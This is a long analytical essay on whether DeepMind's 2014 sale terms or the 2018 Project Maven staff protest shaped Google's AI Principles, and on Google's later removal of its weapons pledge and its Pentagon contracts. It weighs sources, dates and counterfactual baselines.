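# Google's AI Principles, the Dropped Weapons Pledge and DeepMind's Influence

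## The companies, the pledges and what counts as influence

Google's AI Principles are the company's public rules for developing and selling artificial intelligence. Google published the first version, *AI at Google: our principles*, on 7 June 2018. It contained seven objectives and a list of four kinds of use that the company ruled out, including weapons and surveillance that violates international norms. The list followed months of employee protests against Google's part in Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google removed the list on 4 February 2025. In April 2026 it signed a contract that lets the US military use its AI models on classified networks.

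Google bought DeepMind, an AI laboratory in London, in January 2014. The lab's founders reportedly obtained a promise that its technology would never be used for military or surveillance purposes, along with an ethics board (together, the 2014 terms). Eleven years later the lab's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, co-signed the post that announced new principles without the weapons pledge.

### Who builds the models and who sells them

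Google is the American company behind the search engine, YouTube and the Android phone system. Sundar Pichai is chief executive of both Google and its parent, the holding company Alphabet. Hassabis founded DeepMind in November 2010 with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman to build artificial general intelligence, a program that can do intellectual tasks at least as well as a person. Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 article in The Economist's magazine *1843*, put the price Google paid for DeepMind at $600 million. Under the deal, DeepMind was to operate as a separate entity while drawing on Google's cash and computing power. In 2017 DeepMind billed other Alphabet companies £54 million and lost £282 million.

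Google had another AI research group during those years, Google Brain. In April 2023 it merged Google Brain with DeepMind to form Google DeepMind. Hassabis told his staff in *Announcing Google DeepMind* (2023) that the new unit would work closely with Google's product divisions. A year later Pichai moved the remaining model-building teams from Google Research into the same unit (*Building for our AI future*). Google DeepMind therefore builds Gemini, the family of models behind Google's chatbot and many of its other products.

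Google Cloud rents computing power and software to outside customers. In 2024, TIME reported that Google Cloud's customers included the militaries of Israel and the United States, and that its contracts included AI developed inside DeepMind. Government use has grown since then. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's generative AI platform, runs on Gemini. *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it had 1.5 million daily users in June 2026, up from 80,000 at its launch the previous December. Civilian agencies also use Gemini and pay almost nothing for it. In November, *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini* (Will, 2026) reported that Google had extended a deal that had previously charged each agency 47 cents for a year.

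Because of this division of labour, a lab can promise that its own researchers will not design weapons while another division sells the lab's general-purpose models to an army. The 2014 promise, as TIME described it, was wider and covered anyone's use of DeepMind's technology. But it would not have applied to Google Brain's work in 2018, because it covered only DeepMind's technology. The merger removed most of that distinction, since one unit now builds nearly all of Google's large models. If the promise still held in its reported form, it would presumably apply to Gemini. Google supplies Gemini to the Pentagon, which suggests that the promise has lapsed or was never as strong as people think.

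### The main dates

- January 2014: Google buys DeepMind.
- April to June 2018: thousands of Google employees sign a petition against the company's part in Project Maven, and dozens resign the following month, according to Kelleher (2018), in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*. Google publishes its principles on 7 June.
- July 2018: DeepMind signs a public pledge, run by the Future of Life Institute, not to take part in or support lethal autonomous weapons, meaning weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention.
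- 20 April 2023: Google merges DeepMind with Google Brain.
- 4 February 2025: Google removes the prohibited-uses list, as Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) reported the next day.
- April 2026: Google signs the classified Pentagon contract, which allows "any lawful government purpose" in the words of Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*.
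- 5 August 2026: Pichai and Hassabis (2026), in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, tell staff that Hassabis will become chair of Google DeepMind. Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then its chief technology officer, takes over the running of the unit and reports to Pichai.

These dates raise two questions. The first is what caused the 2018 pledges. DeepMind's conditions of sale, the staff protest and concern for Google's reputation are all possible causes, and they may have acted together. The second is how durable the constraints linked to DeepMind were once they conflicted with something Google wanted.

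The questions are partly independent. The 2014 terms were DeepMind's own, so their fate matters even if DeepMind had nothing to do with the 2018 principles. The list of prohibited uses lasted about six years and eight months. Nobody outside the company can say how long the 2014 terms lasted, because neither Google nor DeepMind has announced whether or when they ended.

### Three senses of influence

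"DeepMind influenced Google's rules" could mean that the lab caused a rule to exist, shaped its wording, or kept it in force. People often confuse these claims, but evidence for one can be weak evidence for another.

Suppose a supermarket chain buys a small food laboratory. A newspaper then finds an unsafe dye in the chain's sweets, and the embarrassed directors ask the laboratory to write a public list of additives the chain will not sell. The chemists name twelve dyes and set a limit for each. The newspaper's finding caused the rule, and the chemists shaped its wording. Two years later, a supplier offers cheaper sweets containing one of the twelve dyes. The chemists object but have no power to keep the rule in force, and the purchasing director removes that dye from the list.

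The chemists might instead have demanded a ban as a condition of selling their laboratory, but the chain's lawyers might have written it so loosely ("harmful dyes", with the chain to judge what is harmful) that it prevented nothing. The chemists would then have caused the rule but had no say in its wording. Or they might have played no part in creating or wording the ban, but kept it in place by threatening to resign whenever somebody proposed dropping it.

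DeepMind would have caused the 2018 principles if Google had such a list because of the lab. It would have shaped them if the lab's people or earlier commitments accounted for what the list covered and left out. It would have kept them in force if those people or commitments made the list last longer or made Google apply it more strictly. Helping to remove a rule is also influence over it, which matters here because Hassabis signed the 2025 post.

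"DeepMind" can mean the founders who negotiated the sale, the executives who have run the merged unit since 2023, or the researchers. In May 2024 nearly 200 of the lab's workers signed a letter calling on its leaders to cut off military users' access to DeepMind technology. The signatories wrote that they believed the leadership shared their concerns. Three months later, four people with knowledge of the matter told TIME that Google had done none of what the letter asked. The researchers' support for a rule therefore does not show that the executives defended it.

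### The baseline

DeepMind's influence is the difference between what Google did and what it would have done if it had never bought the lab. Any claim that DeepMind caused something therefore depends on an estimate of what Google would have done without it, called the baseline.

A little notation makes the point clearer. Let *p₁* be the probability that Google adopts a public ban on weapons work by the end of 2018, given that it bought DeepMind, and let *p₀* be the same probability had it not bought DeepMind. The effect of the purchase is

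*p₁ − p₀*.

Google did adopt the ban, so with hindsight one can set *p₁* at 1, which leaves 1 − *p₀*. Suppose that the Maven protest would have produced a ban in nine out of ten versions of 2018 without DeepMind. Then *p₀* is 0.9 and the purchase accounts for 0.1. If the protest was certain to produce a ban, the purchase accounts for nothing, however sincerely the founders wanted one. (These figures are purely illustrative.)

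The lab gets no credit in that last case because the comparison is meant to help founders of other labs decide whether to sell to a large company on ethical conditions. They need to know what such conditions change, which excludes any rule the company would have adopted anyway.

The method has a known weakness in cases of what philosophers call overdetermination, where each of two causes would have been enough alone. If two people push a car that either could have moved alone, removing either one changes nothing, yet it would be odd to conclude that neither moved the car. Likewise, if the staff protest and pressure from DeepMind would each have been enough in 2018, the subtraction gives zero for both. The baseline therefore measures the difference DeepMind made, but it is a poor guide to how much praise anyone deserves.

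The same comparison applies to the pledge's wording and to how long it lasted. If Google without DeepMind would have published a ban on weapons but not on surveillance, the lab gets credit only for the surveillance clause. If Google without DeepMind would have dropped the whole list in early 2022, the lab kept it in place about three years longer, but if Google would have dropped it in February 2025 anyway, the lab had no effect on how long it lasted.

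Describing what would have happened if Google had not bought DeepMind takes some guesswork. DeepMind would still have existed. According to Hodson, Hassabis did not need to sell, because there was plenty of cash on hand and he had sketched a plan to pay for research by designing games. Another large company might have bought the lab, perhaps on similar terms. Google would still have had Google Brain, and probably Project Maven. It is harder to judge how strong the staff protest would have been. If people from DeepMind strengthened it, it would have been weaker without the purchase, and the two explanations of the 2018 principles are no longer separate. Any value for *p₀* is therefore a fairly uncertain judgement.

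### The evidence and its gaps

Timing is the easiest evidence to collect. Google published the principles a week after it said it would not renew the Pentagon contract, as SpaceWar's *Google won't use artificial intelligence for weapons* (2018) noted, and more than four years after it bought DeepMind. This order is consistent with the protest having triggered the principles, but it doesn't show whether Google would have banned weapons in writing if it had not already made a similar promise to DeepMind.

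Pichai signed the 2018 text, and Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, signed the 2025 post, Google's *Responsible AI*. The signatures show who took public responsibility for each text, but very little about who drafted it or argued against it beforehand. Wording can sometimes provide that evidence. Phrases in the 2018 principles that also occur in earlier DeepMind documents would suggest that the lab contributed to them, while a mismatch would count against it. The texts differ on at least one point, since the reported 2014 promise excluded all military use, whereas Google said in 2018 that it would keep working with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue.

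The most telling evidence of a pledge's durability is what DeepMind's leaders did, in public or by reliable report, when a customer wanted something the rules forbade or a colleague wanted the rules gone. A promise is easy to keep until somebody offers money to break it. Silence is hard to interpret, because executives may have objected in private and been overruled.

Comparing Google with other companies is the closest thing to a test of what it would have done without DeepMind. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reported that OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had all agreed to Pentagon terms similar to Google's. Such "any lawful use" terms let a government use an AI model for anything the law permits, with no binding limits from the supplier. Only Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon responded by ordering the military and its contractors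 to stop using Anthropic's products. The other companies that agreed did not own DeepMind, so by 2026 owning the lab did not visibly set Google apart. But this is only a handful of companies, and their decisions were hardly independent, since they watch one another closely and Google could point to its rivals' contracts when it defended its own.

The agreement under which Google bought DeepMind appears never to have become public. Hodson's description of a separate contract from the same period, the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, relies on one unnamed person familiar with the transaction, and DeepMind refused to answer detailed questions about it. TIME reported the promise about military use without quoting any text. The two accounts are also hard to reconcile. Hodson's source described an ethics board with solid legal backing to control the lab's most advanced technology, while TIME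 reported that an independent ethics board met only once and was soon replaced by the AI Principles. Perhaps there were two boards, or one that lost its purpose after 2019, but outsiders cannot tell without the documents.

The military contracts are not much easier to study. Outsiders know the 2026 Pentagon contract mainly through press reports that quote parts of it. The news site The Intercept had to sue to get records of the military's dealings with Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Biddle, 2026, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*). The 2018 principles, the 2025 post and the merger memos are public and in Google's own words, so there is no doubt about what the company said. Because they are also publicity, they are a poor source for its motives.

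Much of the remaining evidence comes from people who took part. Sebastian Mallaby's book about Hassabis and DeepMind, *The Infinity Machine*, draws on more than thirty hours of conversation with Hassabis, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby’s New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis*. That access gives the book detail available nowhere else. But Hassabis negotiated the 2014 sale and co-signed the 2025 post, so he has more reason than anyone to present the two as consistent. The employees who speak to reporters, often anonymously, mostly want to stop the military contracts. Both kinds of testimony are most credible when they go against the speaker's interest.

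## The view that DeepMind's sale conditions shaped Google's rules

When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it reportedly accepted limits on military uses of AI that applied only to DeepMind's technology. So when Google needed a rule for the whole company in 2018, it already had a stricter one for DeepMind, and at least one of the lab's founders was resisting Google's work for the Pentagon. The strongest argument for DeepMind's influence is that Google published its rule when it did because of the staff protest, but singled out weapons and surveillance because of the 2014 terms.

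This view is right only if the sale conditions existed and a promise about one lab led to rules for the whole company. The evidence that the conditions existed is fairly good, but there is much less evidence that they affected the 2018 principles.

### What Hassabis and others have said about the terms

The earliest evidence is a reply Hassabis gave at his public lecture at the British Museum in November 2015, after an audience member told him he had "taken the Yankee dollar" by selling to Google. According to Bell (2015), *Will smart machines out-create us?*, Hassabis replied that DeepMind had joined Google partly because senior people there liked the idea of its ethics committee, and added, "We had already ruled out obvious things such as military or intelligence applications."

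That remark shows that DeepMind had a policy against military work, but not that Google had promised anything, since "we" may have meant DeepMind alone. According to Turner, in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Hassabis also said that under the acquisition agreement "no technology coming out of DeepMind will be used for military or intelligence purposes". Turner was a research scientist at Google DeepMind until June 2026 and left because of the Pentagon contract. The Verge traces what seems to be the same statement to a 2015 interview with Wired, but paraphrases it as covering military or surveillance applications.

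Later accounts vary too. TIME's 2024 article on the staff letter said the pledge covered "military or surveillance purposes". Eight months later, the same reporter wrote "military or weapons purposes" in the introduction to an interview with Hassabis, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* (Perrigo, 2025). In the interview, Perrigo said Hassabis had signed a contract in 2014 under which Google wouldn't use DeepMind's technology for military purposes, and asked whether he had compromised. Hassabis said he didn't think so, but he didn't dispute that the contract existed. Hassabis's biographer Mallaby, interviewed by Goldsmith in *The Many Challenges of AI Safety*, mentioned only military purposes, and said the sale conditions also included an ethics committee separate from Google's leadership.

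| Account | Uses excluded | Whose words |
|---|---|---|
| Bell | Military or intelligence | Hassabis, at a lecture in 2015 |
| Turner | Military or intelligence | Hassabis, as Turner quotes him |
| The Verge | Military or surveillance | A paraphrase of Hassabis's 2015 interview |
| TIME | Military or surveillance | The reporter's, in 2024 |
| Perrigo | Military or weapons | The reporter's, in 2025 |
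| Goldsmith | Military | Mallaby, in 2026 |

The differences in wording would matter in some cases. A program that sorts intercepted phone calls for a civilian spy agency would breach a ban on intelligence work, and probably a ban on surveillance, but not a ban on military use alone. Face recognition for a city police force would breach only the surveillance version. Analysing drone footage for the Pentagon would breach every version if it used DeepMind's technology. The uncertainty about wording therefore matters little for Project Maven, but it matters more for the surveillance clause in the 2018 principles, because the word "surveillance" comes from journalists, while Hassabis was recorded saying "intelligence".

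The accounts also differ on whose use of the technology the promise covered. The sentence Turner quotes covers use by anyone, while Perrigo's question describes a promise about Google's own actions. A company lawyer could argue that the latter left Google free to sell the technology to an army.

The Ethics and Safety Review Agreement doesn't settle the matter. Hodson did not mention a military ban, and the ethics board's control covered only DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever the lab might create it. That control would have had little bearing on the image-recognition software of 2018, which was far from general intelligence. If Google promised to keep DeepMind's existing technology away from armies, the promise was presumably in another document or in a part of this one that Hodson's source did not describe.

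The six accounts are not independent. Hassabis is the source for three of them, and Mallaby spent many hours interviewing him. TIME did not say where its information came from. Hassabis also had a motive to make the terms sound strong, since at the British Museum he was defending his decision to sell. But he was a Google vice president describing his employer's commitments in public, and Google could easily have corrected him. Google therefore probably promised something about military use, although outsiders cannot be confident of the exact terms.

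### Why Google agreed

DeepMind's founders did not need to sell, and they could compare offers because Facebook had also tried to buy the company. Hassabis spent much of 2013 negotiating. Google co-founder Larry Page was also a sympathetic buyer. He had said early in his career that he built Google solely to found an AI company, and his father had studied neural networks in the 1960s.

Google was mostly buying DeepMind's people. DeepMind had hired many of the leading researchers in deep learning, the technique behind most recent progress in AI, and they could leave if they disliked the new owner. An ethical condition that reassured them also helped Google, because it made them more likely to stay.

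The condition probably also cost Google little. DeepMind was then best known for a program that learned to play old Atari games, and there were no large military sales for Google to give up. This is a reason to believe that Google agreed to the terms, but also not to read much into its agreement. A company may accept a ban that costs it almost nothing and still resist the same ban on its cloud business, where governments are large customers.

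### How a rule for one lab could have spread

The sale conditions may have shaped Google's rules by setting a precedent. Google's lawyers had already written a restriction on military use, and its executives had worked under it for four years, so in 2018 it would have been awkward for Google to argue that such a ban was unworkable. Researchers at Google Brain could also reasonably ask why DeepMind's work had protection that theirs lacked.

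Remarks by Diane Greene, who ran Google Cloud, do not fit this view very well. In April 2018 she told employees at a company meeting that Google was drafting ethical principles, and she promised not to take on more work like Maven until they were in place. She also said she was sorry that Google had signed the Maven contract before it had such guidelines. Fortune (2018) took this account from the news site Defense One, which relied on unnamed sources. If the 2014 terms had been serving as a model for the rest of the company, it is odd that the head of the division selling to the Pentagon spoke as though Google were starting from nothing. She may have said more than the sources passed on, or may never have seen DeepMind's contract.

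DeepMind's researchers could also have influenced Google by being hard to replace. DeepMind spent £200 million on staff in 2017. Hodson found that many employees felt closer to Hassabis and his mission than to Google, and argued that this gave him considerable power because Google did not want them to go to Facebook or Apple. If Google's executives feared that military contracts would drive them away, a public ban was an easy way to keep them.

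This argument has two difficulties. First, the founders and early employees could not leave with their money from the sale until their "earn-out" date, which was still ahead in early 2019. Hassabis's share was probably worth about £100 million. Resigning in June 2018 might therefore have cost the people with most influence a lot of money, though not researchers who joined later. Second, the argument requires Google's executives to have expected DeepMind's staff to resign over work that another division was doing with other people's software. DeepMind's researchers may have cared about that, but it is a less personal grievance than seeing an army use their own inventions. In the 2024 letter, about 5% of the lab's staff likewise asked for limits on DeepMind's own technology.

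TIME said the AI Principles soon replaced DeepMind's ethics board, which suggests a less obvious connection between the lab's demands and the principles. Google may have wanted one policy for the whole company partly to avoid needing a separate authority for the lab. If so, DeepMind's demands helped cause the principles, even if its leaders disliked the result. But TIME reported only that the principles followed the board, and Google could have published them for different reasons and then found the board unnecessary.

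The remaining possibility is that DeepMind's leaders simply argued for a ban, and they had opportunities to do so. Mallaby told Goldsmith that Hassabis secretly pressed Google's leadership for an independent safety board between 2016 and 2019, so he was already discussing the control of AI with them when Google wrote the principles. Mallaby learned of that campaign through leaks, and DeepMind's general counsel tried to tell him he was not allowed to publish it.

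Because Hassabis works this way, the lack of any public record of him lobbying for the 2018 principles is weak evidence that he did not. Some invented numbers make the point. Suppose you start out thinking it equally likely that he lobbied or didn't. If he did, there is an 80% chance that it stayed secret, and if he didn't, there was nothing to find. After finding nothing, the probability that he lobbied is

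(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.44,

which is only slightly below where you started. For an executive who usually campaigns in the open, with a 10% chance of keeping it secret, the same silence would reduce the probability to about 0.09. Still, secrecy only explains why evidence might be missing. It gives no positive reason to think that Hassabis lobbied for a ban on weapons.

### Suleyman's clash with Google over Maven

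The evidence about Mustafa Suleyman, the DeepMind co-founder who led its work in health care, is more direct. The New York Times described his part in the dispute in January 2022, when he left Google for the venture capital firm Greylock. According to the extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind Co-founder Leaves Google After a Rocky Tenure*, he was "a key voice" in DeepMind's efforts to keep its technologies out of military applications, which led to a clash with Google when it joined Maven, a flagship AI project with the Defense Department. Silicon UK's *DeepMind Co-Founder Suleyman Departs For Investment Firm* also put him among those who resisted Google's work for the department.

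This is the best single piece of evidence for the view. Suleyman co-founded DeepMind and could speak directly to Google's leaders, which most of the petition's signatories could not. The Times also linked the clash to Google joining the project rather than to the later protest. If he objected that early, DeepMind was pressing Google before thousands of its employees did, and its influence was at least partly separate from theirs.

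But the account is only a sentence long and omits the date of the clash, the people he argued with and, more importantly, what he asked for. He may have wanted Google to keep DeepMind's technology out of Maven, as the 2014 terms reportedly required, or to leave the project altogether and adopt a rule against such work. Only the second demand would have pushed Google towards company-wide principles. The Times's wording, about DeepMind's efforts to control "its technologies", fits the first demand somewhat better, while Silicon UK's broader description fits the second. The Times added that Google eventually pulled out of the project, but did not say that Suleyman was the reason.

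Opposing Maven is also different from writing the principles, since thousands of employees opposed the contract and very few of them can have helped write the text. Someone who wanted Google out of military work entirely might well have been disappointed by the principles, which allowed that work to continue in other forms.

Suleyman moved to Google's headquarters in California only at the end of 2019, about a year and a half after Google published its AI principles. His title when he left, vice president of product management and policy for AI, therefore doesn't show that he helped write them. In 2022, he said DeepMind had experimented with "different oversight boards, with different ethical charters" and that he wasn't sure the effort had definitely succeeded. He did not claim credit for Google's principles in the remarks that Silicon UK quoted, although he would have had good reason to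 mention such a success.

### Who drafted the 2018 principles

Google has named at least one of the drafters. Its staff profile *Jen Gennai, Director of Responsible Innovation* says that Gennai "co-authored the AI Principles with a multi-disciplinary group of experts in 2017". In 2018 she set up the team that puts the principles into practice. If the 2017 date is right, work on the principles began before the petition of April 2018, so the protest did not start that work.

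The early start is evidence of DeepMind's influence only if DeepMind prompted it, and Google had other reasons to want rules for AI in 2017. Gennai had led user research in Trust and Safety and founded Google's product fairness testing team. Her background suggests that the early work may have been mostly about whether Google's products treated people fairly, with the list of prohibited uses added later. If Google was going to write principles anyway, the drafting in 2017 raises the baseline probability *p₀* at least a little, so the purchase deserves less credit.

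A 2017 draft of the principles would help settle this, but none appears to be public. If the draft already banned weapons, the protest could not have been the source of the ban, and DeepMind's earlier promise would become a much more likely source. If it contained only general objectives, the list of prohibited uses was probably a response to Maven.

No published account appears to name a DeepMind employee as a drafter or reviewer of the principles. Gennai's profile does not list the other experts, so some of them may have come from the lab. Even so, this silence is stronger evidence than the silence about Hassabis's private lobbying, because companies like to publicise their help in writing well-known ethical rules, and Hodson described favourable publicity as one of DeepMind's main sources of leverage over its owner. If DeepMind's staff had played a large part, somebody would probably have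 said so by now. They may still have commented on a draft, as people in many parts of Google presumably did.

### Why the terms did not stop Maven

Google took the Maven contract after agreeing to the 2014 terms. Since that promise did not keep Google out of a military drone project, critics of the view can reasonably doubt that it led to a general rule against such projects.

The usual reply is that the terms covered only DeepMind's technology, so Google could use other software for Maven without breaking its promise. This is a good defence of Google's conduct if Hassabis described the terms accurately, and there is no need to assume that Google had broken the promise by 2018.

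It gives weaker support to the claim that the promise shaped the principles. If the terms did not cover Maven, then Google's leaders were treating DeepMind as an exception and felt free to do military work elsewhere. They did so for about four years. The promise did not change between 2014 and early 2018, so it cannot by itself explain why Google changed its policy in June 2018.

This objection does not rule out a more modest version of the view. It seems quite plausible that the 2014 terms made Google more responsive to the protest, even if they do not explain why it acted when it did. Its leaders already knew that some of their best researchers objected to military work, and a DeepMind founder was making the same argument as the petition. But DeepMind's contribution would then depend on how strongly Google would have reacted to the protest alone, and the 2014 terms provide no evidence of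 that.

The overlap between the two sets of rules is also weaker evidence of DeepMind's influence than it looks. Both reportedly restricted military uses and some form of spying, but the protest over Maven would have put both subjects on Google's 2018 list even if nobody writing it had heard of DeepMind's terms, since people worried that Maven's analysis of drone footage would help to choose targets.

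## The view that staff protest and concern for reputation produced the principles

Google employees asked for a written ban on weapons work about two months before the company published one. In a letter to Pichai, reproduced by TechSparx (2018), they called on him to cancel Project Maven and to "draft, publicize and enforce a clear policy" that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology.

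The protest is therefore the obvious explanation for the 2018 principles, and it could account for them without any influence from DeepMind. People who accept this explanation disagree about what moved Google's managers. Some think organised employees forced them to make the pledge. Others think the managers conceded as little as they could, and wrote the pledge to protect Google's image, its recruiting and its chances of winning bigger government contracts. If the second group is right, Google was always likely to drop the pledge once it got in the way of business.

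### From the contract to the principles

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in April 2017 because its drones recorded far more video than its analysts could watch. Conger and Cameron's *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones* reports that the Pentagon wanted software to detect up to 38 categories of objects, and that Maven also let it track people as they came and went from different places.

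Google joined in September 2017. Aileen Black, of its defence sales team, described the bidding to colleagues as a five-month race among the big AI companies, in emails published in The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018). Google was a subcontractor to ECS Federal, a Virginia company, under terms that barred press releases unless both sides agreed.

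Some employees objected almost at once. A campaign organiser who used the name Kim told Tarnoff, a co-founder of the magazine *Logic*, that dissent began around September 2017. The early objectors came from Google Cloud, the communications team, Google Brain, DeepMind and elsewhere. They took their concerns to Greene and to the human resources and ethics compliance teams, which dismissed them. They then described the project on Google's internal social network, and the strong response encouraged them to help write the letter to Pichai.

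Most employees outside Google Cloud did not hear about the contract until February 2018, according to Bloomberg's *Google engineers refused to build security tool to win military contracts* (2018). Early that year, nine engineers in the cloud division refused to build an "air gap", a security feature that keeps a customer's data on physically separate machines. The feature would have helped Google win sensitive military work. Urs Hölzle, Google's top technical executive, said the company would postpone it. Current and former employees told Bloomberg that the engineers' refusal was a catalyst for the larger protest.

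Conger and Cameron made the contract public in March. Kim said the letter collected about a hundred signatures on its first night and a thousand within the next day. At a company-wide meeting, a woman who had left the Defense Department to avoid such work asked what voice employees had besides the question session. Kim remembered Google co-founder Sergey Brin replying that the chance to ask was their voice and that very few companies would offer it. Another 500 or 600 people signed that day.

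The number of staff who had signed the protest letter rose from about 3,100 in April, according to Defense One's *Google is Pursuing the Pentagon’s Giant Cloud Contract Quietly* (2018), to more than 4,000 by early June, according to Bergen's *Google Staff AI Revolt Jeopardizes Pentagon Cloud Deals* (2018). Four thousand people were roughly 5% of Google's full-time staff. Tarnoff gives a final figure of nearly 5,000.

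Far fewer employees resigned, about a dozen by most accounts. Kelleher and Tarnoff both wrote "dozens", which is probably too high. Gray (2018), in *Google Employees Resigning Over Controversial Pentagon Contract*, relayed the first report of resignations on 14 May. Castelino (2018), in *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons*, noted that more than 1,000 academics eventually signed a petition supporting the employees. Kim thought the academics' letter put particular pressure on Fei-Fei Li, who led AI research at Google Cloud and was a professor at Stanford.

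On 1 June, Greene told cloud staff that Google would not renew the contract when it expired in March 2019. She also said the company expected to announce its guidelines the following week, which it did.

### How much money Google stood to lose

Greene had told employees that the contract was worth only $9 million. Black's email gave a total of $25 million to $30 million, of which Google would get $15 million over 18 months. On 8 June, a day after the principles came out, Greene admitted in an internal note that her information had not always been accurate and that the contract "actually was a different number". She wrote that she had not corrected the figure sooner because the correction would have leaked and set off another round of press coverage.

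The better-known figure is $250 million a year, which The Intercept presented as the revenue Google expected from this work. Black's email is less clear: "As the program grows expect spend is budgeted at 250 M per year." She may well have meant the Pentagon's spending on the whole programme. Maven cost about $70 million in 2017, according to the Center for Public Integrity. Google's $15 million over 18 months comes to $10 million a year, about a seventh of that, and the same share of $250 million would be about $36 million. Google's share could also have grown, so the email alone doesn't show how much the company expected to earn.

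Whatever the Maven contract was worth, it was valuable mainly for the contracts that might follow. The largest was JEDI, a planned contract to supply the Pentagon with cloud computing, worth up to $10 billion over ten years. A senior defence official told Defense One that Maven was a "pathfinder" for further work with Google, and Black wrote that Maven was directly related to the Pentagon's move to the cloud.

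Even before the protest, Google was unlikely to win JEDI, because it lacked its rivals' security certificates and experience. But even a small chance of winning $10 billion was valuable. If Google had a 5% chance (an invented figure) and the dispute over Maven halved it, Google lost $250 million in expected revenue, many times what it was earning from Maven.

### What the organisers say they won

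In *Google has made a dangerous U-turn on military artificial intelligence*, William Fitzgerald, a former member of Google's policy team who helped organise the protests, told Olson that Google had been under intense pressure for years to take military contracts. He remembered cloud staff building the infrastructure for top-secret Pentagon projects in 2017. On this account, Google was moving firmly towards military work until its employees obstructed it.

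Fitzgerald may have misremembered who visited that year. He recalled a visit from Patrick Shanahan, then deputy defence secretary, but a leaked timeline of the project records an October visit from Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who helped to lead Maven. There may have been two visits. Fitzgerald's later verdict that the victory was "an anomaly in Silicon Valley's trajectory" matters more, because he played down his own campaign when an organiser would have good reason to present it as a turning point.

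Reporting from the time supports the organisers' main point. In May 2018 Bergen, citing people familiar with the plans, wrote that the backlash and wider criticism of how technology companies used data had prompted Pichai to act, and that he and his lieutenants were drafting ethical principles. Wakabayashi and Shane (2018), in *Google will not renew Pentagon contract that upset employees*, reported that Google dropped Maven hoping to head off a rebellion.

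Managers had also spent months defending the contract. They held three two-hour meetings, for the American, European and Asian offices, which any employee could join. Kim recalled that they kept saying ethics was hard, and that they couldn't put the business on hold while they worked out where the line was. Another employee told Bergen that a recent argument for going ahead was that a less scrupulous rival would otherwise do the work. Managers who already planned to leave Maven would hardly have gone to this trouble. The organisers didn't expect the decision to leave. Some were losing heart by June, and Kim called the decision "a huge surprise".

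Although only 5% of the staff objected and a dozen resigned, the objectors could influence Google because they included many of its top AI researchers, who were expensive to replace. Members of the AI team also said that Pentagon work would make it harder to recruit others. Scarce skills can't be the whole explanation, because Bloomberg pointed out that the air gap was not very difficult to build and that Google could easily have found other engineers to do it. Publicity probably mattered at least as much. One group of employees tracked press coverage of Maven, and another made daily jokes about it for an internal site, which managers began to use as a measure of discontent.

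There was also precedent at Google for the protesters' position. After Edward Snowden's revelations about government surveillance in 2013, several engineers threatened to resign over claims that Google had helped, and Hölzle supported them. Google had also usually let government contracts expire at companies it bought. The robot maker Boston Dynamics, for example, earned more than $150 million over 13 years from federal contracts, which ended the year after Google bought it in late 2013.

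That purchase came weeks before the DeepMind deal. If Google was already giving up a subsidiary's government work, DeepMind's founders may have been asking for little more than Google's normal practice when they negotiated the 2014 terms. That would make it harder to argue that Google learned its reluctance to do military work from DeepMind. The founders would still have gained something by getting the practice in writing, since it changed after Greene arrived in 2015 to run Google's cloud business.

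DeepMind's employees took part in the protest from early on, which makes it harder to estimate what would have happened without them. But Kim named them alongside people from at least three other parts of the company, and the campaign spread to offices from Seattle to Zurich, so it probably didn't depend on them. The lab itself seems to have been more concerned with its own position. A person familiar with the decision told Bergen that DeepMind had assured its staff it wasn't involved in Maven. This fits the narrower reading of Suleyman's clash with Google, that he was trying to keep the lab's technology out of the project.

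Scholars have mostly counted Maven as a win for the employees. For *$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers' Resistance Guide*, Abdalla (2025) searched nearly 12,000 American newspaper articles and found about 150 political actions by workers at Google and Microsoft. Petitions and other passive internal protests made up 22% of these actions. Abdalla lists the end of the Maven contract among the early successes, but argues that successes became rarer as companies retaliated more and signed contracts that they could not cancel under pressure from staff. Haydn Belfield had earlier studied a handful of selected cases of activism by AI researchers.

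Abdalla's study helps explain how companies adapted, but it assumes that the protest over Maven succeeded and does not test whether Google would have left the project anyway. The best evidence that the protest influenced Google may be how the company behaved afterwards. Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, told Fortune that the company shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. She is hardly a neutral source, but a company has little reason to make organising harder if it thinks organising achieves nothing.

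Comparing the employees' demands with the outcome shows where their influence ended.

| What employees asked for | What Google did |
|---|---|
| Cancel Project Maven | Let the contract run to March 2019 without renewing it |
| Publish a clear policy | Published the principles on 7 June |
| Never build warfare technology | Ruled out weapons but kept other military work |
| Apply the policy to contractors | Listed only what Google itself would not design or deploy |

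On 1 June, six days before the principles were published, one of the organisers emailed the petition's signatories to celebrate, telling them "we worked to make this happen". The email also urged them to make sure that Google did not cut them out of the process, so they evidently weren't writing the principles themselves. The protest may therefore have caused the pledge while leaving managers free to choose its wording.

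### What managers were protecting

Critics of the technology industry use "ethics washing" to describe ethical rules that a company adopts mainly to look responsible and that change little about what it does. On this view, Google's managers wrote a pledge to quieten employees and journalists while leaving most government business open. A column in Fortune (2018), published a week before the principles, argued from the Maven case that the public probably can't rely on technology companies to police themselves. Olson drew the same conclusion from Maven in 2025, after Google had dropped the pledge.

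The leaked emails from September 2017 show that managers worried about Google's reputation long before the petition. Li warned that the contract was "red meat to the media". She and Greene had been promoting an idea they called humanistic AI, and she asked colleagues to be "super careful to protect these very positive images". Black thought the news would eventually come out and wanted Google to release it on its own terms.

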